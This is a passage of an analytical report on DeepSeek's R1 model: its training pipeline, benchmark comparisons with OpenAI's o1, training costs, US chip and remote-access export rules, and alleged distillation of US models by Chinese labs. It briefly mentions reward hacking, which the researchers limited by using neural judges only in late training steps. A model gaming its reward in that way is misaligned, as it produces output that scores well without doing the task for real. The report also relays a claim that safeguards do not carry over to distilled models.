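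4. A second round of reinforcement learning. Rules still determined the rewards for reasoning, while neural judges scored helpfulness and safety. The researchers used the judges only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, to limit reward hacking.

The scores after each stage show what the extra work achieved. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

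| After which training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Cold-start data | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| First reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Rejection sampling and fine-tuning | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Second reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 was far more pleasant to use than R1-Zero but hardly better at mathematics, and it was worse at the science questions. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1 scored 78.8% and R1-Zero 88.1%. The simplest part of the method had produced nearly all of the reasoning ability. This weakens the case for relying on secrecy to protect such abilities, since simple methods are easier to rediscover.

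### R1 against o1

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024, about five weeks older than R1. They had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so they copied its scores from OpenAI's reports. The table also includes V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base as R1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software bugs. Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

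| Benchmark | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 22% | 75% | 80% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites AIME 2024, MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified as evidence of how small the gap had become. These are three of the benchmarks on which R1 beat o1, each by less than one percentage point. On AIME 2024, the lead was about a tenth of a question out of 15. The 2025 exam is a better test because it took place after DeepSeek had trained R1, so its questions could not have been in the training data. o1 did better on that exam, by less than one question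 out of 15.

The result on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence about reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model without reasoning training, scored 50.8%, higher than both R1 and OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to check, and R1 scored only 7 points higher than V3 on this benchmark, compared with 41 points higher on AIME 2024.

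R1 was clearly weaker on knowledge and practical coding. It scored below o1-preview on GPQA Diamond, where OpenAI had reported 73.3% in September, but far above it on AIME 2024, where OpenAI had reported 44.6%. R1 also couldn't use tools such as search engines or calculators, and it did worse when a prompt included worked examples. DeepSeek had closed most of the gap with OpenAI in mathematics and contest programming, where a program can check the answers, but less of it elsewhere.

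Ordinary users were less able to tell R1 and o1 apart. Four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted rankings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers.

### The smaller models

DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. It made them by fine-tuning existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen series and Meta's Llama series on about 800,000 examples it had produced in training R1. It did no reinforcement learning on the smaller models.

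The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini at 63.6%. Even the smallest model scored 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1. But the smallest model's skill was fairly narrow, as it trailed GPT-4o by 16 points on both GPQA Diamond and a programming test.

Guo and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size fine-tuned on R1's examples scored 72.6% and took much less work to train. A large collection of good chains of thought was therefore more useful to a small developer than the reinforcement learning recipe.

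OpenAI's decision to hide o1's chains of thought looks sensible, at least commercially. If users could have collected them in bulk, other companies could have trained on them without working out any method. Hiding chains no longer gives any developer that protection, because R1's are visible and DeepSeek (2025) released the model under a licence that lets people use its outputs to train other models.

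### Was there a secret to protect?

One could object that R1 is a poor test of secrecy, because the main idea was already public. Researchers had known since 2022 that language models solve more problems when told to think step by step. On the day o1 launched, Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* suggested that o1 could be understood as an extension of that technique. STaR, another method from 2022, had a model write its own chains of thought and fine-tuned it on those that led to correct answers. Wu (2024), in *OpenAI Releases o1-preview*, described o1's training in nearly the same terms on launch day. OpenAI researchers also discussed o1's use of reinforcement learning in a talk the company posted in October 2024.

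The objection is largely right about the idea, but it overstates how much the public research helped. Researchers had published several other ideas that seemed just as promising. One was to train a network to judge each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer. Another was tree search, in which the model systematically explores many branches of a solution, a technique used in Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. Guo and colleagues tried both, and neither worked well enough in large-scale training. OpenAI's post did not reveal which approach it had used, so DeepSeek had to discover for itself that rewarding correct final answers was enough.

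DeepSeek also had to work out many practical details. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, for instance, the team set ε in the GRPO formula to 10. Guo and colleagues explain that a low value discards much of the training signal, while a high one can make training unstable. Ding had suspected in 2023 that a lack of such know-how would keep Chinese developers from copying OpenAI's methods even when OpenAI had published a paper about them. For o1 they had only a blog post, but working out the missing details delayed DeepSeek by a few months at most.

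A forecaster gains little by accepting the objection. If o1's announcement revealed the main idea, the announcement of the next advance will often do the same, because a company that sells access to a model has to show people what it can do. The charts in OpenAI's post showed every competitor that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and that more of it worked better. That helps a developer decide where to use scarce computing power, even if it learns nothing else.

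It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek needed this hint. It was already working on reinforcement learning for mathematics before o1 appeared, and had published GRPO by then. Guo and colleagues also describe a test on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from August 2024, which they chose because it could not have been trained on any of o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They don't make clear whether they ran this test before o1's launch or only chose a model from before it. If they ran it earlier, they had found the approach independently, and OpenAI's silence would have protected even less.

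The test also bears on the suspicion that DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, which the company denies. The method improved a model with no exposure to o1, but 22.3% is far below R1's score, so the result doesn't show how R1 reached that score. Other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 give a stronger reason to think the method was sufficient. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, could not be completely sure that R1 had not used OpenAI examples, but thought these attempts suggested that DeepSeek would not have needed them.

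OpenAI has not published how it trained o1, so nobody outside the company can check whether DeepSeek rediscovered the same method or found a different one that works about as well. The second possibility is a bigger problem for forecasts built around US laboratories, because keeping a method secret doesn't protect a lead if competitors can get the same result another way.

The 130 days also start when OpenAI showed o1-preview. OpenAI must have discovered the method and trained the model some time before that, so its real lead was longer. During that earlier period, nobody outside the company could be sure that the approach would work, and secrecy may have helped OpenAI a good deal. A company that neither announced nor sold a dangerous capability might hold its lead for longer than OpenAI did with o1.

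The method spread quickly after DeepSeek published it. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that nearly all the work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) relies on GRPO with the same rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the paper, so people who wanted to repeat the work had to assemble their own questions, but this does not seem to have stopped them.

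R1 suggests that knowing a method works can be most of what a lab needs to reproduce it, if the lab already has a strong base model and enough computing power to experiment. But R1 is a single case, and its method turned out to be simple. A forecaster estimating how long o1 would stay ahead could have learned more from testing V3 than from how carefully OpenAI kept its method secret.

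## Compute, chips and the cost of training

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning worked because the company already had V3, and training a base model takes far more computing power than the reinforcement learning that follows. If a chip shortage keeps developers from the frontier, it should have stopped DeepSeek from training V3. The company used H800s, which Nvidia made for Chinese customers by weakening its H100 after the US restricted exports in October 2022, as Gregory Allen told Congress in his *Written Testimony*. An H800 calculates about as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, which is a handicap when thousands of chips train one model.

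### What V3 and R1 cost

The widely quoted $5.6 million cost of training V3 comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek calculated it from GPU-hours, each of which is one graphics processing unit (GPU) running for an hour. Training on each trillion tokens of text took 180,000 GPU-hours, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000. DeepSeek added the hours for two shorter stages and multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. The longer version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives a similar calculation for R1.

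| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
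| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

R1 added only about 5% to the cost of V3. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips for 198 hours, and R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. MiniMax, another Chinese company, trained its M1 model with reinforcement learning on 512 H800s for three weeks, at a cost of about $530,000, according to a table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated V3's cost, a suspicion that Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* dismisses as implausible. Anyone can check the number roughly. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so

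6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. OpenAI later used 2.1 million H100 hours to train its open-weight model gpt-oss, so V3's total is plausible.

Much of the saving came from using only part of the model for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. If V3 had used all its parameters for every token, the same text would have taken 18 times as much arithmetic. DeepSeek also did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. It arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while they exchanged data, which partly made up for the H800's main weakness. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B performed no better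 than V3 but took 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many hours as V3 took on H800s.

### What the sums leave out

DeepSeek says V3's total excludes earlier research and the experiments that tested designs and data, which Allen numbered in the hundreds. R1's total also excludes trials of a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips before committing to the full-sized one. V3's fine-tuning used outputs from an early model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours listed for fine-tuning seem far too few to include training that model. Neither total includes salaries. The $2 rent accounts for a share of the hardware and electricity, but a company that owns its chips must pay for every chip, including those that sit idle or run failed experiments.

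In *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), the research firm SemiAnalysis objected that the V3 figure had misled people about what DeepSeek spends. According to TechSpot, the firm estimated the whole operation at about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, and $1.6 billion in total costs.

If the count of 50,000 chips is right, they could supply 1.2 million GPU-hours a day, enough to complete V3's entire training run in a little over two days. Renting that many chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $876 million. But the count is uncertain and reportedly includes H20s, which are less suited to training.

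Repeating V3's training would cost roughly $5.6 million for a developer that already had the design, the data and the engineers. Building a company that could work out the design cost an estimated $1.6 billion. Forecasters need both figures, because DeepSeek published enough of its method to bring later developers' costs some way down from the larger figure towards the smaller one.

### The market fall of 27 January

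On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% and the company lost roughly $600 billion in value, a record for a single day. That evening, McKenna asked whether DeepSeek's claims were too good to be true (*Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, 2025). DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month earlier and had not yet published R1's, so investors were reacting to a month-old figure for a different model.

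Many investors apparently concluded that if good models needed fewer chips, AI companies would buy fewer. Amodei expected the opposite in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that companies spend the savings from more efficient training on more capable models because those are worth so much more. Four days after the fall, Patel and colleagues were already describing soaring H100 prices. Rents for newer chips also support Amodei's argument. The hourly rent for a B300, a more recent Nvidia GPU, rose from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.19 a year later, according to figures from the start-up Liquid Compute in *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times.

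Amodei also thought V3's cost was in line with the existing trend, and gave the following argument.

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about four each year.
2. The comparable US models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were about a year old, so a new model of the same quality should cost about a quarter as much.
3. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, by an amount worth roughly another factor of two in cost.
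4. A cost of about one-eighth would therefore be normal.

Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Eight times V3's cost is about $45 million, so if Sonnet cost that much or less, V3 was at best on trend. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute provide an independent check. They are 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Sonnet and 3.4 × 10²⁴ for V3, a ratio of almost exactly eight.

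The match depends on two uncertain numbers. Epoch AI labels its estimate of Sonnet's cost speculative, and the annual factor of four is Amodei's guess. The one measurement he cites from his own team, published in 2020, was a gain of 1.68 times a year from better algorithms. At that rate, V3 should have cost about 30% of what Sonnet did, and one-eighth would have been well ahead of trend. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls, so he had reasons to play V3 down. Still, he seems right that falling costs had made a cheap model of V3's quality likely around then, and that the novelty was that a Chinese company trained it first.

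### Training compute and the legal lines

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute let readers compare developers by how much computation they used instead of how much money they spent. Epoch labels each estimate confident, likely or speculative, depending on how well the evidence supports it.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Label | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | private | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely | 126 |
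| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | open | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | confident | 139 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | private | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | likely | 139 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | open | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 145 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | private | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | private | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | November 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely | 145 |

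GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, if the speculative figure is right, and scored five points higher. Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much as R1 and scored about the same. More compute clearly helps any one developer, but it is a poor way to rank models from different developers because some use it much more efficiently than others.

Governments have nevertheless used compute to decide which models to watch, because developers can estimate it before they train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the US, a 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it on the day R1 came out. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

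R1's compute against those lines is

4.0 × 10²⁴ / 10²⁵ = 40% of the EU line
4.0 × 10²⁴ / 10²⁶ = 4% of the US line

R1 would reach even the EU's compute threshold only if its actual training compute were 2.5 times Epoch AI's estimate. DeepSeek's own figures suggest the estimate is slightly too high, because R1 took 5% more GPU time than V3, while Epoch AI's estimate for R1 is 18% higher than its estimate for V3.

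A forecast based only on training runs above either line would have missed R1 and the other two open-weight models in the table, but caught GPT-4, which scores 13 points below R1. The EU's law is a little more flexible than such a forecast because the European Commission can also designate a model below the line as a systemic risk, although someone has to notice the model first. The problem also grows if the line stays fixed while the compute needed for a given ability falls. At Amodei's rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2025 would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁴ a year later.

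Newer Chinese models may have crossed the EU line of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates above end in 2025, before DeepSeek released V4 and Moonshot released Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its training compute also depends on the share of them used for each token and the amount of training text. If both were the same as for V3, training would have taken about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With half that share, it would have taken 0.7 × 10²⁵, below the line. Both figures are far below 10²⁶.

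### Where the shortage hurts

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

A company needs chips to serve its customers as well as to train models. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on one. V3 or R1 would therefore use as much compute as V3's training did after generating about 44 trillion tokens, or 4.4 billion answers of 10,000 tokens each, a length reasoning models often reach. By mid-2025 some cloud platforms were seeing less use of DeepSeek's models, and the founder of one Beijing start-up had switched to a competitor because DeepSeek's model was "too slow", according to eWeek's *DeepSeek's AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*.

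A developer with slow service loses customers, but this hardly affects the open-weight crossing date because other companies can host a published model. TechInsights (2026) notes that large cloud companies already offer Chinese models alongside models from other developers.

Chinese chips have so far been a poor substitute for Nvidia's in training. Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips for R2, the successor to R1 expected in May 2025. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but they could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) presents the episode as a sign of the limits of Chinese processors.

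By April 2026, TechInsights was describing DeepSeek's V4 as a GPT-5-class model that ran on Huawei chips. That is progress, but running a model is easier than training one, and the description does not establish which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. DeepSeek is also moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Huawei's hardware is still far behind Nvidia's. Its forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200 when running models.

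### The rules on rented chips

Export rules had also left Chinese companies free to rent Nvidia chips in other countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the rules, had once advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China. But in May, BIS confirmed that sending advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies required a licence, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

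In November, BIS closed most of the rental route. A rule that took effect on the 19th requires a licence to give Chinese companies remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" in one data centre or several linked ones, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). That is about 750 H100s. In Toyo Keizai, an S&P analyst estimated the threshold at roughly one megawatt of electrical capacity, low enough to cover most data centres. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying US companies.

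DeepSeek used 512 chips for R1, which is below the threshold. V3 took 2,788,000 GPU-hours, which is less than two months on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips and would be about 155 days on 750 similar chips. A company could therefore repeat both models on rented chips without a licence, though slowly. A model that needed ten times V3's compute would take more than four years on those 750 chips.

Moonshot AI looks most exposed, because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, says Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million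 deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for computing power in Europe.

Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed that date. The delay is not strong evidence about chips, because one of Reuters' sources blamed it partly on US companies' measures against distillation, and the rental rule had been in force for only days. Providers with existing Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences. The rule could still push GLM-5.5 into 2027, but its main effects are still to come. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of GLM-5.5's size.

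The rule may also have loopholes. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* points out that Chinese companies can still lease data centres inside the US. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observes that BIS had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. A court challenge therefore seems possible.

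### Ceiling, delay or price

A simple model helps to turn the shortage into a forecast. Suppose the leader has k times as much compute as the follower, and the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of g each year. If the two developers are otherwise equally good, the follower reaches that level later by

delay in years = log k / log g

Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's reported chips were within a factor of two or three of what the main US AI companies had. If the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year, as he also guessed, a lab with half as many chips would be 6 months behind, and one with a third as many would be 9.5 months behind. He judged DeepSeek-V3 to be 7 to 10 months behind US models, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The agreement may be partly luck, since the chip gap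 and the yearly rate are both guesses. If the compute needed only halved each year, the predicted delays would double.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the November rule's possible effect. Foreign rentals make up about 23% of China's computing power in 2026, according to an estimate the bank Natixis cites in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. Losing all of these rentals would add a little over two months to the average Chinese developer's delay. A developer that lost half its compute would fall another six months behind, and one that lost three-quarters would fall another year behind. If US companies take over the chips that Chinese customers give up, k will rise further.

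Amodei made a stronger claim about the limits of Chinese AI. He expected AI that surpasses almost everyone at almost everything to require millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027, and thought well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting that many. He also thought R1 had benefited from a brief period in which reinforcement learning was new and cheap, so that several companies could make good reasoning models, and that this period would soon end. It had not ended by late 2025, when Alibaba and Moonshot were still producing strong reasoning models with little more compute than R1. Those models needed far fewer than a million chips, so they do not test his stronger claim.

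The evidence so far fits the view that the chip shortage delays open-weight models in reaching a given capability threshold much better than the view that it stops them. The threshold stays fixed while the compute needed to reach it falls, so a developer with a fixed supply of chips should eventually get there unless efficiency gains stop. The shortage also means more engineering work, slower service and fewer experiments. It is more plausible that the shortage keeps developers from reaching the frontier, which keeps moving as the leaders buy more chips, and this is one reason to keep expecting US companies to cross new thresholds first. Forecasters should therefore estimate when an open-weight model will cross a threshold by adding some months to the date of the first crossing, and should add more if the gap in total compute widens.

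## Distillation and how far followers depend on leaders

In distillation, a developer trains its own model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). This lets a developer with few chips get some of its training data from a competitor with many. If Chinese developers rely on distillation, part of their progress depends on what US companies release, and their lag behind those companies will change when the companies restrict access.

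A simple formula shows how. Suppose a US model crosses a capability threshold on date F, and its developer opens it to the public on date P. A follower needs s months to reach the threshold by its own efforts, or d months if it can learn from the public model. It then gets there on

the earlier of F + s and P + d

Suppose a follower needs 12 months to match a US model alone (s), but only 5 months after release if it can distill from the model (d). If the US company releases its model at once, the lag is 5 months. If it waits six months, the lag grows to 11. If it waits a year, the lag is 12, because the follower will have matched the model alone by then. Holding a model back can therefore add at most s − d months to the lag, or seven here. Nobody has measured s or d, and most of the published evidence consists of counts of the questions followers asked the leaders' models.

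### What a student learns from a teacher

Distillation is an ordinary technique. A year after Google released its language model BERT in 2018, other developers distilled it into a smaller one, DistilBERT, according to Quanta Magazine. In the original method, the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher model gives to every possible output. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial services don't reveal enough of these probabilities, so outsiders can only collect the teacher's text and train their own model to predict it.

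*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists four uses for a teacher model: writing practice material, supplying chains of thought for the student model to imitate, cleaning up training data, and grading the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading matters most for tasks that a simple program can't check, such as converting a large piece of software into another programming language.

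Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. The narrow skill of DeepSeek's smallest distilled model suggests that a student model can learn a way of working through problems without gaining all of a larger model's knowledge. The student also sees the larger model's answers only to questions the student's developer thought to ask.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that copied answers mostly give a model a starting point. Beren says the large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, and that training on another model's attempts at that stage does harm. He knows the practice first-hand from working at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils. But a teacher model can still help during reinforcement learning by grading answers, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude models this way.

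In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic also says that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or cyberattack even when the answers it learns from contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic bases this on its own experiments but gives no figures. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the student. If Anthropic is right, a US company can't keep followers from gaining a dangerous ability just by refusing to answer dangerous questions.

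### What US companies and agencies allege

Soon after R1's release, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without permission. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free ride" on US companies' work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. In the memo, quoted by Just Security, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect the outputs of US models automatically.

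Eleven days later Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic had traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, to three Chinese companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

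By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers and reporting much larger numbers. It gave totals for five of them over different periods, so comparing the daily averages is fairer.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
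| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's chains of thought to train three versions of Qwen. Alibaba's place at the top of the table counts against Interconnected's earlier essay *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, which argued that independent companies distil because they lack data, while those inside large technology groups can use their parent's data. The essay noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large groups distilling.

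US agencies have made even stronger claims. CyberScoop reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which they called "the core—not merely a supplement" of those companies' strategy. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies date DeepSeek's campaign to at least late 2024, before R1 came out.

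Anthropic's logs are good evidence that people at these companies collected answers on a large scale, though no outsider has published a check of them. The logs are weaker evidence of how much the answers improved the Chinese models. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls. It argues that people are wrong to take China's rapid progress as proof that the controls don't work, because much of that progress came from US models.

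### What the Chinese companies answer

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published. Guo and colleagues wrote that V3-Base, R1's base model, was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that they had not deliberately added material generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly.

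This answer covers the base model but not anything DeepSeek trained after R1. The answer and the agencies' date could both be right, since DeepSeek could have been querying US models in late 2024 for some other purpose. Other laboratories' replications of R1 are still the best evidence in DeepSeek's favour.

Most of the public detail about the alleged distillation comes from the accusers. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Anthropic's February claims when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Anthropic's September claims, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

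### How much distillation contributed

No one has independently estimated how much of any large Chinese model's ability came from distillation. CNAS explains that a direct test would require training the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without it. Outsiders have neither the data nor the base model, and the training could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Researchers have instead estimated how much text was copied. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February post contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, and concludes that even a third of the copied text would be larger "by orders of magnitude". A third is 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times as much, or about one order of magnitude. DeepSeek made under 1% of the exchanges. At Lambert's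 rate of tokens per exchange, that comes to 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data.

The later figures are larger. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth to a quarter of all the text DeepSeek used to train V3. That rate comes from different campaigns, however, and Alibaba may have discarded much of the text.

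Other researchers look for traces of a teacher model in its student. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, from 2025, measured how closely models resemble one another and how often they misstate their identity. It found signs of heavy distillation in most well-known models, including proprietary ones, except Claude, Gemini and the Chinese model Doubao. The signs were stronger in base models than in finished assistants. DeepSeek's explanation, that the web is now full of AI-written text, may account for this.

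In August 2026 a group from the University of Tübingen and other institutions found that, on some questions, the reasoning of Moonshot's Kimi K3 closely resembled the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither a DeepSeek model nor Inkling, from the US company Thinking Machines, showed such a resemblance to Claude. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, the researchers cautioned that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Their findings are still the most specific independent evidence of distillation by Moonshot.

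The R1 paper contains something close to the controlled test that CNAS wants, though on a small Qwen model. Training that model on R1's answers improved its mathematics far more than reinforcement learning alone did. The much larger V3-Base, trained by reinforcement learning without any example answers, did better than either version. Copying therefore helped most when the student was weak, and a developer with a strong base model may need teachers much less, at least in mathematics. On long programming tasks, where rewards are harder to define, a good grader could help more.

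### Copying against independent skill

If Chinese developers advance mainly by copying, they should struggle to match a private US model, whose answers they cannot collect, until a model of similar ability becomes public. If they advance mainly by their own skill, they should match the private model after about the usual lag, which Epoch AI puts at seven months on average.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are the obvious test cases, because the company never released them to the general public and says it has seen no attempts to distil them. But the test becomes less informative over time, because US companies keep releasing stronger public models. A Chinese model that matches Mythos in 2027 might have learned from one of those.

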